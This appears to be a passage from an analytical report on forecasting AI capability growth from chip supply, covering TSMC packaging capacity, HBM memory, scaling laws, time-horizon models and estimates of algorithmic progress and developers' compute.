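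Publication delays shorten the warning. TSMC reports its revenue about two weeks after each quarter ends, so a wafer finished in the middle of a quarter appears in the figures about eight or nine weeks later. If the finished chip ships ten weeks after the wafer is finished, only a week or two of warning is left. TSMC's report is still earlier than Nvidia's accounts, which come out about a month after the quarter ends and show the same chip's sale about 12 weeks after TSMC's report. But AI chips used only about a tenth of advanced wafers in 2025, so a jump in TSMC's revenue could just as easily come from phone chips.

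Blackwell gives a rough test of the timetable. Nvidia had to correct a flaw in the first design, and mass production of the revised chip began in late October 2024, according to a press report cited in TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #CoWoS*. If that date refers to packaging, a delay of 6 to 10 weeks would mean the first revised chips shipped between early December and early January. They must have shipped before late January, when the same press report expected shipments to start, because Nvidia recorded $11 billion of Blackwell sales in the quarter that ended on 26 January. Dell, which assembles servers, confirmed that it was already shipping Blackwell systems to customers including the cloud company CoreWeave, though those early systems may have contained chips made before the revision.

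By the timetable, a CoreWeave cluster built from the first revised chips would start a run in March or early April 2025. A 100-day run would end between mid-June and mid-July, eight or nine months after packaging began. A very large cluster would take longer, because its chips arrive over many weeks.

The same calculation gives a forecast for Rubin, Blackwell's successor. TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026) reports that racks of Rubin chips were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud and Microsoft by August 2026, and that Nvidia had promised production shipments for the autumn. If installation takes a quarter and training takes 100 days, the first large runs on chips from those shipments would finish between April and June 2027. Developers could train smaller models sooner on the early racks.

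### From packaging capacity to chips

To turn packaging capacity into a number of chips, a forecaster has to know how many chips fit on a CoWoS wafer, and can estimate this from the chips' dimensions. A Blackwell has two logic dies of about 26 by 33 mm and eight HBM stacks of 11 by 11 mm. Side by side, they take up a rectangle of about 52 by 55 mm. A 300 mm wafer fits 17 of these in straight rows, or about 16 with gaps between them. A Hopper chip (H200 or H20) has one logic die and six stacks, so about 30 fit.

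A straight line between the year-end estimates that Epoch AI uses puts TSMC's capacity at about 60,000 wafers a month in September 2025. If every wafer went to Blackwell B200s and 90% of the packages worked, then:

60,000 × 16 × 0.90 = 864,000 chips a month

864,000 × 2.53 = 2.19 million H100e a month

Changing the assumptions gives:

| Chip | Chips per wafer | Packaging yield | Chips a month | H100e a month |
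|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 16 | 90% | 864,000 | 2.19 million |
| B200 | 16 | 80% | 768,000 | 1.94 million |
| B200 | 14 | 90% | 756,000 | 1.91 million |
| Half the wafers B200, half H200 | 16 and 30 | 90% and 97% | 1,305,000 | 1.97 million |
| H200 | 30 | 97% | 1,746,000 | 1.75 million |
| H20 | 30 | 97% | 1,746,000 | 0.26 million |

A moderate error in yield or in chips per wafer changes the result by about 12%. The choice of chip matters more. A month of H200 production would give twice as many chips as a month of B200 production but 20% less compute, and a month of H20 production would give only an eighth of the B200s' compute.

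Chips packaged around September would mostly have shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Three months of packaging at 2.19 million H100e a month would produce 6.6 million, but actual shipments that quarter were about 4.5 million. The four big designers used only about 85% of packaging capacity, which lowers the estimate to 5.6 million, still a quarter too high. Some of the wafers went to chips with less compute than a B200, and Nvidia was also building up inventory.

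The number of chips per wafer will also change as packages grow. TSMC already makes packages five times the size of the largest single die its machines can print, and plans to make them 9 and then 14 times that size, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*. By area alone, a wafer could hold at most 15 packages of the current size, 8 of the next and 5 of the largest. Larger packages hold more silicon, so compute per wafer need not fall, but a forecaster who assumed 16 chips per wafer would overcount the two larger sizes by at least a factor of two.

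The largest uncertainty in a forecast is often the capacity itself. In October 2024, TrendForce relayed an estimate of 80,000 wafers a month for 2025, but the year-end figures that Epoch AI uses are between 65,000 and 75,000. Forecasts for 2026 differ even more:

| Source of the estimate | Capacity in 2026 (wafers a month) |
|---|---|
| TrendForce, October 2024 | 100,000–120,000 |
| TrendForce, December 2024 | 90,000 (end of year) |
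| Epoch AI's model | 90,000–110,000 (end of year) |
| TrendForce, June 2026 | 120,000–140,000 |

The December figure comes from TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024). The highest estimate is 56% above the lowest, a wider gap than any plausible yield error would produce. TSMC has published only a growth rate, which TrendForce reports as more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027. Growth of exactly 80% a year from the 14,500 wafers a month that Epoch AI assumes for the end of 2023 would give about 85,000 at the end of 2026. This fits the lower estimates better, but "more than 80%" is also consistent with the higher ones, especially if growth was uneven.

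The count also depends on whether it includes capacity outside TSMC. The June 2026 report adds 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month at partner companies that package chips for TSMC's customers. A forecaster who compares an estimate that leaves out these partners with a later one that includes them will mistake the difference in coverage for growth.

### When an indicator stops working

Once an input is no longer the scarcest, the amount produced shows only how many chips the industry could make if everything else were available. Packaging predicted chip output well in early 2025, when AI designers used 99% of the packaging. By the end of the year they used 84%, so a forecaster who still assumed 99% would have overestimated AI packaging by about 18%. New capacity, such as additional packaging lines, can end an indicator's usefulness by relieving the shortage that made it predictive.

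Scarcity also leads designers to change their chips. HBM makers can stack 8 memory dies instead of 12, which in theory gives 1.5 times as many stacks from the same number of dies. *"일단 물량부터 달라"…HBM 품귀에 엔비디아도 눈높이 낮췄다*, a Korean news report, says that Nvidia is considering this for Rubin Ultra, a larger version of Rubin, although the shorter stacks would cost 10–20% more per gigabyte. If memory were the only limit and every chip kept the same number of stacks, Nvidia could make up to 50% more chips from the same memory output. Each chip would have a third less memory if the capacity of each die stayed the same, but SK hynix argues that its newer, higher-capacity dies would make up for much of the loss.

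The reports leave Nvidia's plans unclear. In August, *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* (Li, 2026) described tests, and in September, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) said the company was moving to the shorter stacks. In October, *Nvidia всё же не будет экономить* (iXBT, 2026) relayed a report that most Rubin products would keep 12 layers. The September and October reports could both be true if Nvidia changes only Rubin Ultra. Until Nvidia decides, forecasts of 2027 chip output based on memory supply need a wide range.

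Epoch AI and most analysts measure the HBM market in dollars, which can also mislead forecasters because prices change. According to iXBT, TrendForce expects the average price of HBM to rise another 121% in 2027. At that rate, the market would more than double in value even if factories made no additional memory. A forecaster has to convert spending into gigabytes, which requires knowing prices that suppliers and customers negotiate in private.

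Much of the other evidence is private too. For 2025, JP Morgan estimated that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, used 96,000 CoWoS wafers, while Epoch AI estimated 81,000 for the TPUs alone. JP Morgan may have included chips that Broadcom makes for other customers, such as Meta, but it doesn't publish its method, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap those chips explain. The estimates for Nvidia in 2024 are much closer, at 192,000 and 187,000.

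Such agreement is reassuring only if the estimates are independent. Epoch AI takes its packaging capacity figures partly from TrendForce and the industry website SemiWiki, then checks its results against other figures from the same two sources. TrendForce's news service often repeats reports from Taiwanese newspapers that cite unnamed suppliers or investors. Several matching capacity figures may therefore all come from one unnamed person.

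## How much capability does extra compute buy?

To forecast capability from a chip count, forecasters need to know how many ECI points, or doublings of the time horizon, a given increase in compute produces. They can estimate this reasonably well by comparing models within families that share a training method and differ mainly in size. It is much less clear how much progress would continue without extra compute, because algorithms improved over the same years that compute grew.

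### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, over and over. Its average error on these predictions falls in a regular way as developers spend more compute on training:

error = constant × compute^(−b)

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) traces this relation, called a scaling law, to a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues. Because the formula raises compute to a power, multiplying compute by a given factor always cuts the error by the same percentage, and adding a fixed amount helps less as the total grows. If b is 0.05, ten times as much compute cuts the error by 11% from any starting point. A developer that trained its last model on 10,000 H100s would then need 100,000 for one such cut and a million for the next, if the length of the run and the share of peak speed stay the same.

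*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) starts from a fuller version that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

error = floor + constant ÷ N^p + constant ÷ D^q

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the amount of training text. No amount of compute removes all of the model's error, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Making the model bigger without adding text reduces only the part of the error that depends on N, so extra compute helps most when N and D grow together. For example, four times the compute is enough to double both.

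Users care about what a model can do, not its prediction error, and benchmark scores can't follow a power law for long because they stop at 100%. Mertens and colleagues therefore work with the odds of a right answer (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). They fitted this equation to 809 models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning:

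log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log10(compute) + release period + developer + remainder

The coefficient means that ten times the compute multiplies the odds by 2.2. A model that scored 50% would rise to 69%, and one that scored 90% would rise to 95%.

Compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models. Even with developer and release period held constant, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency use compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th. A single model's compute is therefore a poor guide to its score.

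Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. The top score in their data rose from 30% (Meta's Llama 2 70B, in 2023) to 85% (OpenAI's GPT-4.5, in 2025), an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. They calculate that compute contributed 2.9, algorithms shared by all developers 0.7, and the developer's own methods 0.3. The remainder was −1.3, because GPT-4.5 scored lower than its compute would suggest.

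These shares probably overstate the role of compute. The starting point, Llama 2, wasn't at the frontier, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months earlier and it scores about 13 points higher on the ECI. The compute figures for large proprietary models are a website's estimates, though compute remained the largest factor when Mertens and colleagues left those models out. A bigger problem is that when they split the major developers' models by size, the coefficient was 1.10 for the smaller half and only 0.47 for the larger half. With 0.47, the growth in compute would account for 1.7 of the 2.5, or about 70%.

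### From compute to ECI points

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the ECI and used it to estimate the slope directly. They took three generations of Meta's Llama models and compared the small and large versions within each generation, where the training method stays the same:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the return to compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. The average k was 0.168, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Their ECI scores are 130 and 150, so one unit on the older scale equals about 24 ECI points. Doubling training compute therefore adds about 2.8 ECI points. Separate estimates for the three generations range from 2.0 to 3.3 points.

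*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites training compute growth by a factor of 4.1 a year for notable models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a factor of about 5 for the most compute-intensive models and says the largest runs have likely passed 10^26 FLOP. Fivefold growth is 2.3 doublings a year, worth about 6.4 ECI points.

Ho and colleagues found that the frontier had risen by the equivalent of 13 ECI points a year. By their equation, about 6 of these points come from larger training runs and 7 from better algorithms. The split is very uncertain because it is sensitive to small changes in k. Their own estimate of the contribution from algorithms ranges from about 2 to 12 points.

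Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, twice the recent 2.5-fold annual growth in chip sales. Developers can close the gap for a while by giving the final training run a larger share of their chips, running it for longer, or buying a larger share of the world's output, but none of these can double every year for long. A forecaster who starts from chip supply should therefore expect training compute to grow more slowly than it has so far, unless sales speed up again.

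### Why time horizons might grow in proportion to compute

The calculation above treats compute and algorithms as separate sources of progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that they are linked, because researchers need compute to find better algorithms. If so, a slowdown in compute hurts twice. Their model uses four quantities:

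- Y, the 50% time horizon
- C, the compute for training a model
- E, the compute for research experiments
- A, the factor by which better algorithms multiply the value of training compute

They begin by assuming that the horizon depends only on effective compute, A × C:

Y = F(A × C)

F can be any smooth function. Under this assumption, a model trained with twice the compute and one trained with algorithms twice as good have the same horizon. The equation doesn't include the compute a model uses while answering.

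The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts, so effective compute grows at the rate of C plus the rate of A. The horizon responds with a strength γ, the percentage by which it rises when training compute rises by 1%:

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

The model now needs an explanation of why A grows. Whitfill and colleagues borrow one from the economics of innovation:

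change in A per year ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". A positive β means that new ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ measures how much more researchers discover when they have more compute for experiments. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

If A grows too quickly, the bottom of this fraction outruns the top and progress slows. If A grows too slowly, the opposite happens. Growth settles at the rate that keeps the fraction constant, where β × growth of A equals λ × growth of E:

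growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that when compute grows at its recent pace, algorithmic progress gets halfway to this steady rate within months, so they ignore the transition. They also ignore the delay between getting chips and releasing a model.

Next they assume that training and experiments each take a constant share of a developer's research compute. C and E then grow at the same rate as their total, and the equations combine into one:

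growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Between 2019 and 2025, horizons and research compute both grew at roughly constant rates. Given the other assumptions, that can only happen if γ was constant too, which makes F a power law like the scaling laws for prediction error. γ could in principle change as models get larger, but if it stays constant after 2025, the growth rate of the horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving compute's growth rate would halve the horizon's.

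"Halving" here means halving the growth rate on a logarithmic scale, so a developer whose compute quadruples every year would instead see it double. The developer would still add chips and its models would still improve, but each doubling of the horizon would take twice as long.

### What the model leaves out

The most important assumption is that experimental compute alone sets the pace of algorithmic progress. This rules out what Whitfill and colleagues call a software-only singularity, in which AI systems take over research and rapidly improve their successors with little extra compute. In the equation for A, adding a million AI researchers would make no difference without more chips for experiments.

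They tested a milder version of the objection by also accounting for human researchers. Using estimates for OpenAI, whose staff grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, they calculated that halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by about 45% if hiring continued at the same rate, close to the original 50%. But human staff can't multiply as fast as copies of an AI system, so the small difference doesn't show what would happen if AI did the research.

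Each round of AI progress can make the next one faster if doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles the efficiency of algorithms. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho notes that published estimates fall on both sides of this threshold. He considers a runaway process unlikely because he expects compute shortages to hold it back, but he doesn't rule it out.

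METR found that AI assistance in research caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which suggests that the assumption already fails in part. But the finding doesn't show that Anthropic's experimental compute stayed constant, so a version of the model could still be correct.

It is also hard to infer causes from two steady trends. Between 2019 and 2025, spending on data and the number of AI researchers grew along with compute, so any of the three would have tracked time horizons well. Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked for evidence from models that used the same algorithms but different amounts of compute.

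### The test on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, a graph of log horizon against log training compute should be a straight line within any family of models. The line should have the same slope in every family, since better algorithms would only shift it upwards.

Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose smaller and larger versions use nearly the same training methods. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama they also measured horizons on METR's tasks, but less carefully than METR usually does. This gave 30 data points, each for one model on one benchmark, across a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute.

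The fit used a single slope for all 30 and a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark. Differences in compute explained 90.6% of the variation left after accounting for those starting levels (a shared-slope R² of 0.906).

The line flattened at the top, however. One likely reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest version had too little text for its size. Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's actual compute with the smaller amount that would have reached the same prediction error if the developer had balanced parameters and text. This raised the R² to 0.949. A curve that allows the return to compute to decline fit better, at 0.972, so the adjustment doesn't remove all the flattening.

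The ECI also shows this flattening. Epoch AI gives the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters scores of 115.4, 125.5 and 129.0. All three were trained on the same text, so compute rises in proportion to parameters. The score rose by 3.2 points per doubling of compute between the first two models, but by only 1.4 between the second and third. The scores are uncertain by several points, and the smallest model's 90% interval is 17 points wide, so three models can't prove that returns are falling. But the slope was also much shallower for the larger models in the regression by Mertens and colleagues.

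Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.454 from the adjusted data. Together with the slope from Ho and colleagues, this gives the return to extra training compute when algorithms stay fixed:

| Training compute multiplied by | ECI points gained | Range across Llama generations | Time horizon multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.0–3.3 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 6.4 | 4.6–7.7 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.6–11 | 2.8 |
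| 100 | 18 | 13–22 | 8.1 |

Doubling the horizon through training compute alone takes 4.6 times as much training compute. If experimental compute grows at the same rate and algorithms respond as the model assumes, 2.2 times as much of each is enough. This uses a λ/β of 0.95, which Whitfill and colleagues take from a separate estimate for OpenAI. Under these assumptions, more than half of the benefit of a larger chip supply would come through training, and the rest through research.

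Both estimates of the slope are limited because they rest on Llama and Qwen models that were well below the frontier and came out before reasoning models became common. Developers now use large amounts of compute to teach models to reason, and running the models takes more compute when they reason for longer. Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models from their regression for this reason. When they added the ten excluded models, progress at the frontier appeared to depend less on training compute, although it remained the largest factor.

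### What a slowdown would do to the forecast

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's plans for compute spending up to 2030, as the press reported them. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its past rate. On those plans, OpenAI's compute grows at about the historical pace until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

If compute had kept growing as before, models would reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2029. With the slowdown, they would do so in 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay for the same tasks is longer, at seven years, because models can do only shorter tasks at that level and more of the remaining progress falls in the slow years. Allowing for falling returns increases the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability from two years to seven.

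The projected dates are already doubtful because they assume that horizons double every seven months, the average for 2019 to 2025, and horizons have grown faster since 2024. At the seven-month rate, horizons would grow from GPT-5's roughly 2.3 hours in August 2025 to a work month of 167 hours in March 2029, after 6.2 doublings, which matches the projection. But METR's results had already reached 16 hours by May 2026, about a year earlier than that rate implies.

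A more current calculation can start from 16 hours:

167 ÷ 16 = 10.4

log2(10.4) = 3.4 doublings

At four months per doubling, one-month tasks are about 13.5 months away from May 2026, around the middle of 2027. If compute growth halves immediately and the model is right, each doubling takes eight months, and reaching one-month tasks takes 27 months, until August 2028.

The delay depends heavily on when the slowdown begins. If compute growth halves only after six months, the horizon has already doubled 1.5 times, and the remaining 1.9 doublings take 15 months, for a total of 21. The delay is then 7.5 months instead of 13.5. For tasks that take a person a year (2,000 hours), the same slowdown causes a delay of about 22 months. A forecaster who expects chip supply to slow in 2028 should therefore change near-term forecasts very little and distant ones a lot.

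People still might not be able to hand month-long jobs to AI models in 2027 or 2028. As METR points out, some work is worth automating only if a model succeeds at least 98% of the time, and a 50% horizon doesn't guarantee that.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

Most estimates of algorithmic progress ask how much less training compute a developer needs each year to reach the same capability. Researchers have approached this in several ways:

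- *Algorithmic progress in language models* fits a scaling law to models from 2012 to 2023 and lets parameters and text become more effective each year.
- *The Price of Progress* (2025) follows the falling price of running open models at a given benchmark score and removes the part due to cheaper hardware.
- Whitfill and colleagues solve their own equation for the growth of A, since they can estimate everything else in it.
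- Ho and colleagues attribute to algorithms whatever progress the growth in compute doesn't explain.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds the smallest training run that had reached each level of a benchmark index at each date, and measures how fast that minimum fell.
- Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, uses a public contest to train a small model to a fixed level of error as fast as possible on eight H100s.

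| Source | Gain per year | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | none given | Small models, fixed training text |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× | 1.5–64× | Main training stage, before fine-tuning |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | none given | Cost of running open models |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | 2–37× | Time horizon |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1–50× | Frontier of capability |
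| MIRI | 16× or 60× | 2–200× | Catching up with earlier models |

Estimates of how fast algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability have such wide ranges that most of them are compatible. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that put the halving time for this requirement at six to eight months, which means it falls by a factor of about three to four each year. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because their methods share weaknesses. Developers rarely publish how much compute they used, and many benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. Anson Ho guesses that the requirement falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

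Estimated progress was also less steady than a yearly rate suggests. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, shared improvements multiplied effective compute by 7.5 between the first and last of three release periods, or about 3.5 times a year. The whole gain came between the first two periods, and the estimate hardly changed between the second and third, from around early 2024 to late 2024.

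Unlike the other figures, the high ones from MIRI, an AI safety research institute, measure catch-up, which is how quickly developers can reach a capability with less compute once somebody else has reached it. Followers know that it can be done, and they can use distillation. In one early case that Anson Ho describes, a distilled model kept 97% of the original's performance with 3% of its training compute. But a developer can't distil from a model that nobody has built, so a catch-up rate is too high for forecasting the frontier.

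MIRI's figures are also fragile. The 60 is a weighted average and the 16 a median across capability levels, and the rates for individual levels ranged from about 2 to 30,000 times a year. A reader on the forum LessWrong argued that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had produced the high result in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. When the analyst removed them, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the reader withdrew that objection. Developers may also have tuned later models to the benchmarks, which would make catch-up look faster than it was.

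### Would algorithms keep improving without more compute?

How much a forecast should depend on chip supply is determined by the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. If training compute grows 5 times a year and better algorithms multiply that by 3, effective compute grows 15 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, compute provides 59% of that growth. If algorithms contribute a factor of 60 instead, compute provides only 28%.

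The table shows what this does to the earlier example, in which one-month tasks are 13.5 months away. Training compute growth falls from 5 times a year to 2.2, half the rate on a logarithmic scale, and algorithms keep improving as before:

| Algorithmic gain per year | Compute's share of growth | Months to one-month tasks after the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 59% | 19 |
| 6× | 47% | 18 |
| 16× | 37% | 17 |
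| 60× | 28% | 16 |

Going from the lowest rate of algorithmic progress to the highest changes the answer by only three or four months. If algorithmic progress slows along with compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, the answer is 27 months at every rate. Whether algorithms improve 3-fold or 60-fold a year therefore matters less to a forecast than whether their progress depends on compute.

Earlier work estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where the gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time. Most improvements made training less than twice as efficient, and together, the improvements they tested made it less than ten times as efficient.

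The switch from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer, which nearly all current language models use, brought much larger gains. These gains grew with the size of the training run, and by Epoch AI's reading of the results, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. When the results are extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, this switch and a better balance between parameters and training text account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

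On this view, developers invented a few methods that work better with more compute, then got steadily more out of them by scaling up. Statistics that assign progress to calendar years would make this look like a stream of new algorithms. Forethought, a research organisation, also concludes in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* that the apparent improvement would have been much smaller without growth in compute.

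The evidence comes from very small models, though. Gundlach and colleagues trained their LSTMs with less than 10^17 FLOP and extended the trend a millionfold, to 10^23. They also didn't test the effects of better training data or the later stages of training, which have become more important since 2023.

Some progress continues when compute stays fixed. The contest that Gundlach studied holds the model's size and training text nearly constant, yet efficiency at this scale has improved by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2019. Including better use of data raises the estimate to about 2.2. These gains may not carry over to large models, since contestants can use tricks that work only at one size.

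Anson Ho observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he points to better data as an explanation. Reasoning models spread during that year, and some early ones reached the same scores on science and mathematics tests with about a tenth of the training compute. Developers may still have needed many chips to produce the data and run the experiments, and figures for the final training run don't include those chips.

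The example's forecast is about 16 to 19 months if algorithmic progress does not depend on compute, and 27 months if it depends on compute fully. These two cases are best treated as the ends of a range. The experiments on scale are evidence for the upper part of the range. Progress from better data and AI-assisted research is evidence for the lower part, and would bring the forecast below 16 months if it sped up enough to make up for the missing compute.

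## When do chip supply and capability part ways?

AI progress sped up in 2024, just as annual growth in sales of AI compute was slowing from about sixfold to 2.5-fold. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the best ECI score has risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models, according to Epoch AI.

### A change that chip sales did not foreshadow

Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to models that set a record for their type. One covers 10 non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and the other covers 13 reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The reasoning line started 4.7 points above the other when o1-mini came out, and it rose faster from there. The non-reasoning line, extended to June 2026, reaches about 144. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, a gap equal to 16 months of progress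 at the reasoning line's rate.

Larger training runs can't explain a change of this size. At 2.8 ECI points per doubling of training compute, an extra 8 points a year would require almost three more doublings a year. Training compute would have had to grow about 36-fold a year instead of fivefold, and no estimate of growth in chip supply is close to that.

The best candidate for an early sign is the boom of 2023, when Nvidia's AI sales rose more than fourfold, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. If six months pass between a chip's shipment and the end of a training run, the boom should have affected models from mid-2023 to mid-2024. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, which would fit that window. But it used scores going back to December 2021, and Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. In the newer data,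 the frontier rose only 3.8 points in the 15 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then 6.6 points in the three months to o1-mini. It kept rising at the faster rate long after the boom had ended.

The acceleration may not apply to all kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight types of curve to early results and checked how well each predicted later ones. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. On WeirdML, where models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a single straight line predicted best. WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change. But the three measures that sped up consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

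The first reasoning models probably didn't need the new chips, because teaching a model to reason took little compute at first. Models learn to predict text in pre-training, then learn to follow instructions and, since 2024, to reason in post-training. Much of the reasoning comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that until recently most language models used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, and gives the example of spending $200 million on the first and $2 million on the second. At $2 per chip-hour, $2 million rents 1,000 H100s for six weeks. OpenAI already had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023.

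The experiments behind the method may have needed far more compute. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, so the 2023 boom may have helped researchers find the method sooner. Even if it did, nobody could have predicted from a chip count what they would find or when.

The reply is stronger for the years after 2024. Epoch AI cites one estimate that the compute used for reasoning training grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, reasoning training that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months, and any further increase would need a much larger training budget. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected this growth to last little more than another year. A comment on the forum post *METR Time Horizons* also predicts slower progress once compute limits reinforcement learning. No slowdown had appeared by June 2026, when Claude Fable 5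 scored half a point above the trend line. But if reasoning training now uses a large share of each run's compute, chip supply should matter more to future progress than it did in 2024.

### Who gets the compute?

World supply also says little about how much compute any one developer has. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) published estimates for the five developers believed to have the most. The table sets them beside each developer's best ECI score in the data of 1 September 2026:

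| Developer | H100e, end of 2024 | H100e, end of 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 | Best ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 161.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 157.1 |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 162.5 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 155.2 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 156.2 |

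Laboratories with more compute don't always have higher-scoring models. By the median estimates, Google DeepMind had about a third more compute than Anthropic, yet its best model scored 5.4 points lower, equivalent to nearly five months of progress. The compute ranking is uncertain, though, because Google and Meta don't publish how much of their compute goes to their AI laboratories. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts DeepMind's share of Google's running chips between 32% and 67%.

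OpenAI's figures are firmer because the company disclosed its power capacity: 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts power into chips. Counting its share of the server and other computing equipment, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts and a Blackwell about 2,090. One megawatt therefore runs 688 H100s, or 478 Blackwells worth 1,210 H100e. For the mix of the two that OpenAI probably had in late 2025, the average is about 945 H100e per megawatt:

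1,900 megawatts × 945 = 1.8 million H100e

The full model, which also accounts for rounding and for uncertainty about what the power figures cover, gives 1.74 million. Newer chips do more work per watt, so OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled each year while its power tripled.

Epoch AI checked this estimate against OpenAI's reported spending on cloud compute, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. The spending implies 1.64 million H100e at the end of 2025, close to the original estimate, but 506,000 at the end of 2024, about a third more than the original. By the spending-based figures, OpenAI's compute grew 3.2 times during 2025 instead of 4.5 times. Forecasts depend on the growth rate, which can differ between two methods even when they give similar totals for one year.

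Serving users also took a larger share of OpenAI's compute. The company split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference, after giving R&D more than half in 2024. If R&D took $5 billion of the $6.8 billion spent in 2024, as Epoch AI's figures suggest, R&D's share fell from about 74% to 50%. OpenAI's total compute grew 4.5 times in 2025, but its R&D compute grew only about three times. If training runs received a constant share of R&D compute, larger runs would add about 4.5 ECI points, rather than the 6.1 implied by the growth in total compute. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training, so it trailed OpenAI by less in R&D compute than in total compute.

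Developers can also get more compute without anyone making another chip. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which is equivalent to about 280,000 H100 chips. The rent is part of a bill of $1.25 billion a month. The deal added almost a quarter to the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025, and most of the data centre's chips had been running since early 2025.

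The medians for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of the 16 million running worldwide at the end of 2025 if chips take one quarter to install, or about half of the 12 million running if they take two. The rest went to smaller developers and to uses such as image and video generation, scientific models, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

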